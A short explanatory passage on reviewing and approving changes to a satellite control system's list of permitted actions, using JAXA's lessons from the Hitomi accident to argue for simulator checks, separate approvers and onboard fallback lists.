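NASA's handbook calls for a safety review of every software change. A shield's list is a table of data, but it should get the same review, because Hitomi's thruster settings were also a table. Since the accident, JAXA's rule has been to upload only control settings that engineers verified before launch or have tested on a simulator. A company can build that rule into its tools by having the upload program reject any file without a matching simulator result.

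The people who approve changes to the list of permitted actions should not be the ones who gain most from loosening it. Hitomi's project manager was also responsible for its scientific results, and JAXA concluded that safety had received too little oversight. JAXA now gives the two jobs to different people. At a company that sells satellite images, the team that trains the policy could propose a change, but someone who isn't judged on the number of images should approve it.

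Changes that forbid an action can usually go through faster than changes that permit one, but they can still cause harm. Forbidding momentum dumping because of a suspected thruster fault might leave a satellite with fast-spinning wheels and no way to slow them. Even a stricter list of permitted actions therefore needs a simulator run to confirm that it leaves a way out of every state. Each satellite should also keep the previous list on board in case the new one causes trouble between contacts.
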